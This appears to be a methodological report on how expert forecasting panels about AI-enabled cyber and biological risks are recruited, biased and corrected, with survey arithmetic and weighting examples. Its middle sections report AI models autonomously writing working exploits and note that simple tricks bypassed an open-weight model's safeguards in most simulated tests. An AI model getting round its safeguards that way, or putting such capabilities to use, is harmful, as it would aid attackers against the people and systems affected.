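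The two camps agreed almost exactly about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about what would follow and how soon. This suggests that how a cyber panel is recruited will have less effect on forecasts such as whether AI will ever write a given kind of attack code than on forecasts of how likely that code is to bring down a country's power grid.

The result also weakens the common argument that discussion will correct a lopsided panel. Twenty-two willing people spent far longer on one question than most Delphi panellists could, and their final views still depended mainly on which group they had joined. Adding two sceptics to a panel of ten worried experts would put the sceptics' reasons on record, but would probably change the median very little.

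### The dispute over AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveys every researcher it can reach who has recently published at a leading AI venue, which avoids the bias of recruiting through the organisers' own contacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the organisation contacted around 20,000 people in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses. Respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the result that made the news, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

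Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers who thought the survey had attracted alarmists or encouraged alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to answer because too many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. She also objected that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to Effective Altruism.

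These complaints concern different stages of the survey. The omission of the conferences Mitchell named is a fault in the sampling frame. Dietterich's refusal is a clear case of non-response that biases the results. Van Erven objects to the questions, which could distort the answers even if the sample were representative.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the charge of selection bias in *FAQ*. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, so few can have left in protest when extinction came up. She then supposes that the missing 5% were the least worried people, and that the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped a question on extinction. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, where the answer is still 5%.

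This calculation leaves out Dietterich because he answered no questions. Grace estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people, also answered none. Even if all of them had been less worried than every respondent, the true median would be at about the 41st percentile of the published answers. The median answer might then be a little under 5%, but the field would still be worried.

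The larger gap in the data comes from people who never opened the survey. They make up more than four-fifths of those contacted, and analyzing drop-out can't show how they would have answered. Respondents who gave 5% or more are only about 7.5% of everyone invited. Based on the response rate alone, the share of all invitees who would give 5% or more could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 92.5%. Both extremes are very implausible, but ruling them out requires other evidence.

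The invitation to the Grace survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients couldn't have known that it would ask about extinction. AI Impacts also paid respondents. Response rates were similar across most demographic groups. One of the exceptions was researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia, who replied less often than average and gave higher risk estimates and earlier dates.

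Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about the subject, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. These results make it very hard to argue that a committed minority produced the headline figure.

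The comparison doesn't rule out milder kinds of selection. An invitation about the future of AI progress doesn't mention risk, but it does make clear that the survey will ask for speculation. Researchers who think such forecasts are worthless may have deleted it, and they may also have been the most likely to answer 0% or 1%. The respondents who had thought little about the issue can't represent them, since they were willing to speculate. Comparing medians can also miss differences between groups. So many people choose the round number 5% that the 45th and 50th percentiles are identical, and two groups with that median could have quite different shares of people answering 20%. Comparing those shares would be a more sensitive test.

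Surveys can attract people who are enthusiastic about AI as well as people who are worried about it. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports that people who said they would probably join a survey panel that mixes humans with AI had a more positive attitude to AI than people who said they probably wouldn't, with average scores of 3.63 and 3.13. AI Impacts' respondents also leaned towards optimism, as 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers would consist of people who chose to build AI, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that this choice could make their estimates of the danger lower than those of other informed people.

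AI Impacts could answer much of the criticism because it knew whom it had invited, had kept the invitation neutral and had asked respondents how much they had thought about the subject. The worm survey and the other cyber panels recorded too little for their organisers to respond in the same way.

### What the wider cybersecurity profession reports

A cyber panel's natural comparison group is the rest of the cybersecurity profession. The broadest recent survey is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026. In that survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity over the coming year, and 87% named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers, according to Black & White Path's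 *AI as the Key Driver of Rising Cybersecurity Risks*.

These figures don't settle whether only a concerned minority worries about AI. "Driver of change" includes better defences, so a respondent who welcomed AI tools for finding intruders could have chosen the same answer as one who expected disaster. The 87% figure is closer to a measure of worry, but a risk can grow faster than any other and still be small.

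Neither figure can be compared with a panel's forecast. Suppose the median security expert in one country sees a 2% chance of a major AI-enabled attack within five years, and the median expert in another sees a 30% chance. In both countries, 94% of experts might still agree that AI is the main driver of change. Agreement shows only that people have passed some threshold, possibly a low one, and not how far past it they are. When nearly everyone agrees, their answers also don't distinguish the more worried from the less worried, so a cyber panel that asked its members the same question would learn little about whether it had recruited unusually concerned people.

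Broad surveys ask such questions for good reasons. A busy manager can tick a box in a few seconds, but a usable forecast takes longer, especially for people unused to probabilities. The median expert in LEAP's first three waves spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions. Sponsors of general surveys usually also want to know what organisations are doing. The World Economic Forum found that the share of organisations assessing the security of their AI tools had risen from 37% to 64% in a year. That finding is useful to a security manager but doesn't provide a date or a probability.

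Surveys of chief information security officers have selection problems too. These officers run security programmes, usually in larger organisations, so the surveys will include few incident responders, independent researchers or people who maintain computers at small clinics. Interest in the topic may also affect who replies, and some managers have a budget to defend, which could influence their answers.

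A professional association that surveys its members can count those who don't reply, because it has a membership list. But the list covers only people who chose to join, and many of them may not answer. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, only 26 of the Greek AI association's roughly 250 members responded.

The mix of respondents affects the results even within the World Economic Forum's survey. Chief executives ranked cyber-enabled fraud as their top concern and had shifted their attention to newer risks such as AI vulnerabilities. Chief information security officers, who handle the attacks, remained more concerned about ransomware (in which attackers lock an organisation's data and demand payment) and weaknesses in their suppliers. A survey with more chief executives would therefore have shown more concern about AI.

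## Whether concerned experts forecast better or worse

A cyber panel can be more worried than the rest of its profession and still forecast better. Its members may be worried because they know something their colleagues don't. If so, recruiting calmer experts instead could make the panel less informed.

### Knowledge and concern

Defenders of such panels can argue that few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity to forecast how AI will change cyberattacks. A security manager who last tried a chatbot in 2024 saw a tool that wrote good emails but faulty code. One who spent last month watching an AI agent break into test networks knows more about what attackers can now do, and is probably more worried. If concern often comes from learning about AI, the people best placed to forecast will tend to be concerned, and a panel that excludes concerned experts will lose many of them.

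Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of every 100 cybersecurity experts follow AI closely, and that 18 of those 30 are concerned, compared with 7 of the other 70. Of the 25 concerned experts, 72% follow AI closely, compared with 16% of the 75 unconcerned ones. An organiser who excluded everyone concerned would be choosing from a group in which most people know little about current AI. A panel chosen only for its knowledge of AI would be 60% concerned, compared with 25% of the profession, so a high share of concerned members doesn't prove that the organisers recruited badly.

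But concern can also come before expertise. Someone who reads an alarming book about AI at university may look for a job in AI policy, follow writers who share the worry and study every frightening test result. After five years, this person will know a lot about AI, but mostly the alarming part, and may trust a like-minded researcher's warning more than a stranger's reassuring study. Sceptics can make a similar mistake if they stop reading about AI once they decide the warnings are exaggerated.

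A questionnaire that measures concern and knowledge only once can't distinguish these explanations, because concern and knowledge would be correlated under both. Asking the same people several times would show which tends to rise first. An experiment would be better still: researchers could randomly choose half of a group of security experts to spend a month using current AI models in their work, then compare the two halves' concern and forecasts. They could also test for one-sided reading with a quiz in which some correct answers are reassuring and others alarming. People who studied AI because they were worried might do well only on the questions with alarming answers.

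Even a clear result would show only where the concern came from. People can worry because of solid evidence and still overestimate what will follow, so testing the defence also requires forecasts with known outcomes. Ideally, researchers would compare the scores of equally knowledgeable concerned and unconcerned experts. The cyber surveys described so far didn't record concern in advance, so the evidence comes mostly from how whole panels performed.

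### AI progress since the worm survey

In the worm survey, the median expert expected AI to provide Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. When they answered, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working attacks. Within months, a newer model was much better at this. Halstead and Righetti report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, and only against a test version that lacked some of the browser's defences. On the same flaws, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits. Mythos also wrote attack code for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

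Evidence on less skilled attackers went out of date just as fast. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, and half of the participants had access to leading AI models. On the easiest challenge, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technically trained people, but the effects were generally too small to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. The models refused some requests from half of the people who used them.

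RAND published the trial in May 2026, and a month later its researchers reported a very different result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs by itself. Using models available in April, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had eight hours. No novices took part in the second test, but the researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, which suggests that a novice could have done the same. However, nobody was defending the target machines.

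A panel member who had read only the May study would have been badly out of date on the day it appeared. This supports the defence of concerned experts to the extent that they follow new models more closely than their colleagues do, but it doesn't show that they would have forecast the change.

### How close AI has come to the survey's condition

The survey's condition was that access to leading AI models would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in three months. An elite exploit requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, gives administrator-level control or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems.

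Halstead and Righetti judged in 2026 that AI had not reached this bar, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. Mythos had found a way to take over machines running the FreeBSD operating system. This attack met the first three criteria, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify. They could not rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would qualify, and they thought both groups' dates now looked conservative.

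In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with some of these abilities. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks without help and that simple tricks bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in presenting its own models as safer. But they also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

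In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, which has 200 million users, and the computing cost about $1,000. The attacks require the victim to load a web page, and Halstead and Righetti explicitly exclude attacks that depend on this.

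| What the survey's scenario requires | Closest result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit needs no action by the victim | Mythos's attack on FreeBSD | FreeBSD runs on too few machines |
| It works on more than 10 million systems | GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox | The victim has to load a page |
| A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can build one in three months | Claude Code's results on RAND's challenges | The challenges did not require an elite exploit, and no hackers took part |
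| Anyone can download the model, and no safeguards limit its use | The release of GLM-5.3 | Its safeguards are weak but not absent |

None of these studies gave moderately skilled hackers three months to build an elite exploit, so nobody knows how many would succeed. On this evidence, AI has not met the exact condition, but it could long before the forecast dates. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network built by the AI Security Institute. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's Zero Energy network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did half a year earlier.

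If AI meets the condition in 2027, the superforecasters' median date will have been two years too late and the experts' four years too late. Any unusual worry about AI among the experts would then not have made their date too early. But this is one question, answered by a handful of people whose concern nobody measured, so it can't show whether worried experts usually forecast well.

### Two sets of forecasts in biology

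The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study is a clearer example of forecasts that were too late, because the capability has already arrived. The institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most didn't expect this until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, months after the survey.

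The institute recruited some of its experts at AI-biosecurity workshops and from biosecurity think tanks, where concern about AI is probably more common than among biologists generally. Others came from leading molecular biology laboratories. Despite any concern they had, the experts expected the capability too late. Most superforecasters did too, so adding more generalists would not have corrected the error.

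In another study, on a laboratory trial, experts made the opposite mistake. The trial followed 153 novices for eight weeks as they attempted three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Organisers gave one randomly chosen group access to the internet, and the other access to the internet and the AI models of summer 2025. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks:

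| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI made no detectable difference. The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but made the largest errors, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard a task is for a beginner. The groups were small, and none of the differences between their forecasts was statistically significant. Still, the result is some evidence against the argument that knowing a field makes someone good at forecasting what AI will do in it.

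The institute also ranked respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate gave a median chance of 0.18% that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all 77. But AI helped less than expected in this trial, so the ranking favoured people who expected little from it. A ranking based on the virology test would have favoured people who expected it to help a lot. The lower median therefore doesn't show that good forecasters worry less in general.

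The two studies also cover different abilities. An AI model that does well on a written virology test may not be able to get a novice through eight weeks of laboratory work, and forecasters could underestimate AI on the test while overestimating it in the laboratory.

### Cyber forecasts with known outcomes

The most useful evidence about worried forecasters comes from *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), an online survey about AI in 2025 that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most heard about it through the X posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These figures come from Epoch AI's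 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares the forecasts with what happened.

One question was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to at least medium by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance, and it happened. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* records the same outcome for a version of the question that only eight people answered on a public forecasting site. At one point, the forecast there stood at 85%. The higher figure was closer to the outcome, but one event can't show whether it was the better forecast, since events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance still fail to happen four times in ten.

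The respondents did worse on the Cybench hacking exercises. The best score was 35% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. They were also overconfident, since the ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the answer did so only 70% of the time. Epoch AI found from their explanations that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might bring more scrutiny, so their mistake was partly about how companies would behave.

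Despite being so worried about AI, the group underestimated its progress in hacking. There was no unworried group to compare it with, but Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with those who gave a later date. The later-date group's forecasts for five tests of AI ability, including Cybench, scored slightly better, with a mean of 0.059 against −0.014. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so this difference is tiny, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.39).

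This result comes closer than the others to testing whether people with alarming expectations forecast better or worse, and it shows no clear difference. The test is limited because both groups came from the same worried audience. Predicting an early date also doesn't necessarily indicate concern, since someone may expect very capable machines soon and look forward to them.

All of these questions were about what AI can do or how a company rates it. From December 2025 to 1 July 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a question about harm, which was whether a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and no such attack occurred.

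The threshold was fairly low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as significant disruption. But spying and attacks by criminals without ties to a state didn't count. A credible source also had to report that the attackers had used AI, so the question could resolve as "no" if an AI-assisted attack took place but nobody noticed the AI.

The 4% forecast is weak evidence of foresight because it was the last figure before the question closed, when forecasters had already seen six months pass without a qualifying attack. Even if the crowd had forecast 4% early on, the outcome would have been only weak evidence that it was more accurate than a worried panel. If that panel had said 20% in December, its forecast would have given a "no" an 80% chance, compared with 96% for the crowd's, so the outcome would favour the crowd by only 1.2 to 1.

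### Early capabilities and uncertain harm

The same panel can expect capabilities too late and still overestimate damage. The worm survey may be an example. Its capability dates now look late, while both groups' estimates of worm damage without further AI progress were about ten times what past attacks suggest. An organiser who assumed that worried experts exaggerate, and adjusted all their answers in the calmer direction, would have improved the damage estimates but made the dates even later.

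Forecasts of AI abilities and forecasts of the harm they cause can go wrong separately. An AI company can give a model a new ability in a few months of training. Harm also requires someone who wants to use the ability and victims who haven't protected themselves, and the same ability may help defenders first. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A panel could predict a model's abilities correctly and still overestimate the damage if it overlooked this kind of head start.

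Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory can be too low as well as too high. The 421 respondents to the 2025 survey expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of that year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological progress as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

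Forecasts of serious harm are also much harder to check than forecasts of capabilities. The worm survey's forecasts for 2026 assumed either that AI had stopped improving or that a study at the end of 2025 had found Elite Exploit Uplift. Neither happened, so even a complete record of this year's worm attacks couldn't show which group forecast better.

Rare events pose a different problem, because one year's outcome barely helps distinguish between forecasts. The biosecurity study's median expert gave a major epidemic in 2028 a 0.3% chance, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI has now matched them, so the higher figure can be compared with what happens in 2028. But a year without a major epidemic is 98.5% likely if the higher figure is right and 99.7% likely if the lower one is. It would take nearly 250 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

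Recent news shows that attackers are using the new capabilities, but it doesn't settle how much damage they cause. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google's security analysts found real attacks running at machine speed, including one system that exploited already patched flaws without human input. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that month, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed, but Lambert cautions that cryptocurrency thefts were common long before AI, so they are a poor sign of new harm.

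The same difficulty will affect the next large set of results. When the FBI publishes its figures for cybercrime losses in 2026, readers can compare them with the $25 billion to $31 billion that LEAP's median expert forecast. But the total will include many frauds that didn't involve AI, so a panel could forecast it accurately while badly misjudging AI's contribution.

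## Recruiting a broader panel and correcting an existing one

Organisers can choose whom to invite and record what they need to correct the results later, even though they can't know in advance whether a panel will forecast well. Most of this takes little time compared with what the experts put in, but some of it can be done only before the first invitation goes out.

### Defining the population and building the list

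The target population needs to be defined by a rule that anyone could apply to a list of names, such as "people who have spent at least half their working time for three years defending, testing or investigating computer systems in Britain". Any such rule will exclude some well-informed people, for example AI researchers who study hacking part-time. Organisers who want their views can recruit them as a second group and report their answers separately.

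Some members of the population can't take part, however good the invitation. *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of cybersecurity on US military ships, found that dedicated cyber officers could not talk about their jobs in unclassified settings, so the researchers recruited general crew members instead. If a forecasting panel loses intelligence analysts for the same reason, the report on its forecasts should state that the results don't cover them.

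Security researchers often recruit experts through people they know. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of studies from 2008 to 2018, found that personal contacts and university channels were the most common ways of recruiting experts. In *Batten the Hatches*, 10 of the 20 participants were professional contacts of the researchers and eight more came through recommendations.

An organiser can do better by combining several lists that have different gaps:

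| List | Whom it reaches well | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Members of professional bodies | Security managers and consultants | People who never joined |
| Authors at security conferences | Academics and company researchers | People who defend networks and don't publish |
| People whom software makers credit with finding flaws | Vulnerability researchers, including freelancers | Nearly everyone else, and finders who use pseudonyms |
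| Incident response teams | People who handle real attacks | Staff of organisations too small to have a team |

Someone who appears on three recruitment lists is about three times as likely to be invited as someone who appears on one, so organisers should merge the lists and delete duplicates before drawing names at random. A professional body may offer to forward a message but refuse to share addresses, in which case the organisers can't tell who replied.

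Building the list takes time. For their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 92% of them, but 8% of those addresses did not work. Practitioners who don't publish are harder to find. Recruiting 15 managers of security awareness programmes for *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) took from May to September 2023, even though one of the researchers approached managers in person at a conference for them.

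Recruiting from extra lists may not change the forecasts. Grace and colleagues expanded their survey from two publication venues to six, and where they checked, authors from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. But all six venues publish AI research. An incident responder's job differs more from a conference author's than the jobs of authors at two AI conferences differ from each other, so their answers may differ more too.

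News coverage can bring in replies more quickly. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), on the difficulty of surveying software developers, reports that persuading a developer news site to write about the survey worked best. A panel might recruit forecasters this way through a security news site, but readers would choose whether to take part, and an alarming headline would attract alarmed readers. The organisers also wouldn't know how many people saw the article and didn't respond.

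### Quotas by role

The organiser of a 60-person panel might reserve 15 places each for incident responders, vulnerability researchers and security managers, and divide the remaining 15 between intelligence analysts and academics. This prevents the people who are easiest to reach from filling the panel.

Quotas for each group should count finished questionnaires rather than invitations, because some groups respond less than others. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, spread its outreach roughly evenly across categories but received far fewer responses from some than from others. If incident responders are slow to reply, the organisers keep drawing names from the list until 15 of them have finished, which can add weeks to the work.

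The roles that are hardest to fill may end up with the volunteers who are least typical of their profession. Suppose organisers need 50 invitations to recruit 15 vulnerability researchers but 300 to recruit 15 incident responders. Only one in 20 of the invited responders took part, and those who did may be much more interested in AI than their colleagues. Readers who see only two groups of 15 would have no reason to trust one less than the other, so organisers should publish the response rate for each role.

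Equal quotas are good for comparing roles, but they don't match the mix of roles in the profession, which probably has many more security managers than vulnerability researchers. They also don't correct selection bias within a role.

### Invitations and payment

People are more likely to answer surveys on topics that interest them, so the invitation should appeal as equally as possible to people who worry about AI and people who don't. It could say that researchers want to know how security professionals expect attacks and defences to change by 2030, and that no knowledge of AI is necessary. It should not mention catastrophe or display the logo of a campaigning sponsor.

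People still have a right to know what they are agreeing to and who is paying for the survey. Organisers can put the full description on the first page of the questionnaire and count how many people leave there. Some of those people would have ignored a more explicit invitation, and organisers could not have counted them.

Several surveys of AI researchers have used neutral invitations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) did not mention its content or goals in the invitation, took 12 minutes to complete and had a response rate of 21%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told a random selection of conference authors only that the survey was related to AI and offered them the equivalent of $50, but 6.2% of those who received the email took part. Of the 582 who started, 86% completed every part, so at most 14% left after discovering the subject. The opinions of the people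 who never started are unknown, and some of them may have mistaken the vague offer of money for spam.

Neither survey compared a neutral invitation with an alarming one. An organiser could do so by sending each version to a random half of the list and comparing how concerned the respondents in each group were. With 50 replies to each version, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in the share who are concerned, so only a large effect would be detectable.

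Paying people increases the number who reply. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so they extended the offer to everyone. *Expert Survey* offered no payment and received 53 responses, fewer than its organisers had aimed for. It suggests paying participants in future. But a higher response rate doesn't prove that the additional respondents are less interested in the topic. Repeating the experiment and asking respondents how worried they are would show whether payment brings in less worried people.

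Researchers can also recruit participants in person. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers randomly selected attendees at three AI conferences, asked them to take part and emailed a survey link to those who agreed. About 40% of those who agreed completed the survey. This figure overstates the method's response rate because it excludes people who declined in person. The method also missed people whose employers don't send them to conferences.

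The last column below shows how many people an organiser would have to contact for 60 replies at each of these rates:

| Survey | How the organisers approached people | Share who took part | Contacts needed for 60 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | In person, then by email | 40% of those who agreed to receive the link | About 150 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | By email, with the content left out | 21% | About 290 |
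| Grace and colleagues | By email, with a vague description and $50 | 15% | 400 |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | By email, with only AI mentioned and $50 | 6.2% | About 970 |

Organisers of a long forecasting exercise need to pay each participant more than $50. Paying 60 people the worm survey's average of about $700 each would cost about $42,000. Some people can't accept money because of their employer's rules or the country they live in, so organisers should also offer a donation to charity, as Grace and colleagues did.

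### Recording concern and knowledge before the forecasts

Two or three short questions at sign-up make most later corrections possible. Organizers could ask how worried each person is, from 0 to 10, about AI's effects on cybersecurity over the next five years, and how many hours they spent in the past month using AI agents for security work. A five-question quiz on recent models would be a useful check, since people often overrate their own expertise.

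Organisers need to measure experts' concern about AI separately from their knowledge of it, because people who know more may have good reason to be more worried. Grace and colleagues observed that participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates of the danger. With both measures, an organiser can compare the forecasts of concerned and unconcerned experts with similar knowledge. If the forecasts differ, unequal knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

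The questions take about two minutes, but they can affect the forecasts. Someone who has just rated their worry 9 out of 10 may feel foolish giving a major attack a 2% chance. Asking at sign-up, a week before the forecasts, reduces this pressure and means people answer before they have read any briefing.

Organisers can infer little about selection from the fact that two-thirds of a panel is concerned unless they also know how common concern is in the profession. They can estimate this by sending the concern question on its own to a larger random sample from the same lists. This is easier than collecting forecasts because many people who would never spend an hour on probabilities will answer one question. If 200 people reply and 20% of them are concerned, the margin of error from chance is between 5 and 6 percentage points. Worried people may still reply more often, but the difference in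 reply rates should be smaller than for a long survey about AI.

Organisers should also record how each person reached the survey. *My Privacy for their Security* (2022), a study of how employees see workplace security software, used one web address for public advertisements and another for personal contacts, so the researchers could tell the two groups apart. Separate addresses take little effort to set up and let organisers report results for each source.

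### Following up people who refuse

Surveyors can use public information to compare respondents with people who did not reply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 researchers who responded with 399 randomly chosen researchers who did not, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey of machine-learning researchers, found that respondents had published less influential work on average and were more likely to work in universities.

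Small panels can also compare the people who joined with those who declined. A different paper with the same main title, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), listed the employers and publication records of both groups for its Delphi study. All of those who declined had published on the topic, while five of those who took part had not. Such tables are easy to produce and can show that a panel lacks its field's best-known researchers, but they reveal little about how worried either group is about AI.

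A better check is to ask some of the non-respondents for their views. Müller and Bostrom had asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile or misguided. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The two researchers then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. Two of the three were among the most-cited AI authors. On average, they gave 2025 as the year with an even chance of human-level AI, 25 years before their group's median.

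Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that refusers expected later dates, but warned that the sample was very small. Three people are too few to support any conclusion, and the 25 who refused twice may be the ones most like Dreyfus.

A follow-up can work if it asks for much less and pays more. Suppose an organiser invites 400 people, and the 60 who take part give an average probability of 20%. The organiser picks 40 of the other 340 at random, telephones them and offers $100 for an answer to the single most important question. If 24 of them answer, with an average of 9%, and their answers are typical of all who declined, the estimate for everyone invited is

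0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.7%

The new estimate is about half of what the panel alone would have suggested. It depends heavily on 24 quick answers, and 16 people still haven't replied. The follow-up takes several days of phone calls, but it costs about $2,400, a small part of the budget for a panel of 60, and that money goes to the people whose views are otherwise missing.

### Weighting a panel that already exists

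Organisers can still correct for an excess of concerned members after recruiting if they know who was concerned. They can weight the responses so that people from overrepresented groups have less influence on the average and people from underrepresented groups have more.

Take a hypothetical panel of 21 in which the 14 concerned members answer 30% and the other seven answer 10%, the same split and the same answers as in the earlier two-group example. The unweighted mean is 23.3%. If a fifth of the profession is concerned, each person's weight is their group's share of the profession divided by its share of the panel:

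concerned: 0.20 / 0.667 = 0.3

others: 0.80 / 0.333 = 2.4

The weighted mean is then

(14 × 0.3 × 30% + 7 × 2.4 × 10%) / 21 = 14%

The weighted mean matches the profession's mean, but seven people account for 80% of the weight. If one of those seven had answered 40% instead of 10%, the weighted mean would be 3.4 points higher, while the unweighted mean would be only 1.4 points higher.

The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted people whose average would vary about as much by chance, and the formula is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

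21² / (14 × 0.3² + 7 × 2.4²) = 441 / 41.6 ≈ 11

The correction therefore reduces the panel by about half. Correcting a nine-point bias justifies that loss, but a panel of 21 was already small.

The result also depends on the assumed share of concerned people in the profession, which nobody has measured:

| Concerned share of the profession | Weight for concerned | Weight for others | Weighted mean | Effective sample size |
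|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 2.7 | 12% | 9 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 14% | 11 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 2.1 | 16% | 13 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 20% | 19 |
| 67% (same as the panel) | 1 | 1 | 23.3% | 21 |

If the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, an honest report would give a range of 12% to 20%. If the one-question survey described above put the share at 20%, give or take 5.5 points, that range would narrow to about 13% to 15%.

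A reader can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose an insurer will raise its premiums if the profession's estimate is above 15%. In this example, the estimate is above 15% when more than 25% of the profession is concerned. The insurer therefore only needs to find out whether the concerned share is above 25%, which is easier than finding the exact share.

### When weighting fails

Weighting relies on the unconcerned people on the panel answering like the unconcerned people who stayed away. They may well not, because someone who isn't worried about AI but still spends an afternoon forecasting its dangers is unusual. Suppose the seven unconcerned panellists answer 10%, while their absent colleagues would have answered 4%. The profession's mean would then be about 9%, and the weighted figure of 14% would still be five points too high. The panel's data would not reveal the error, so organisers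 need to follow up some of the refusers even if they plan to weight.

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no members on the panel. If all 21 panellists had been concerned, their answers would contain no information about experts who weren't. Very small groups are nearly as bad. The worm survey had only eight experts in its first wave, so even if Halstead and Righetti had recorded how concerned each expert was, one or two people might have had to represent most of the profession.

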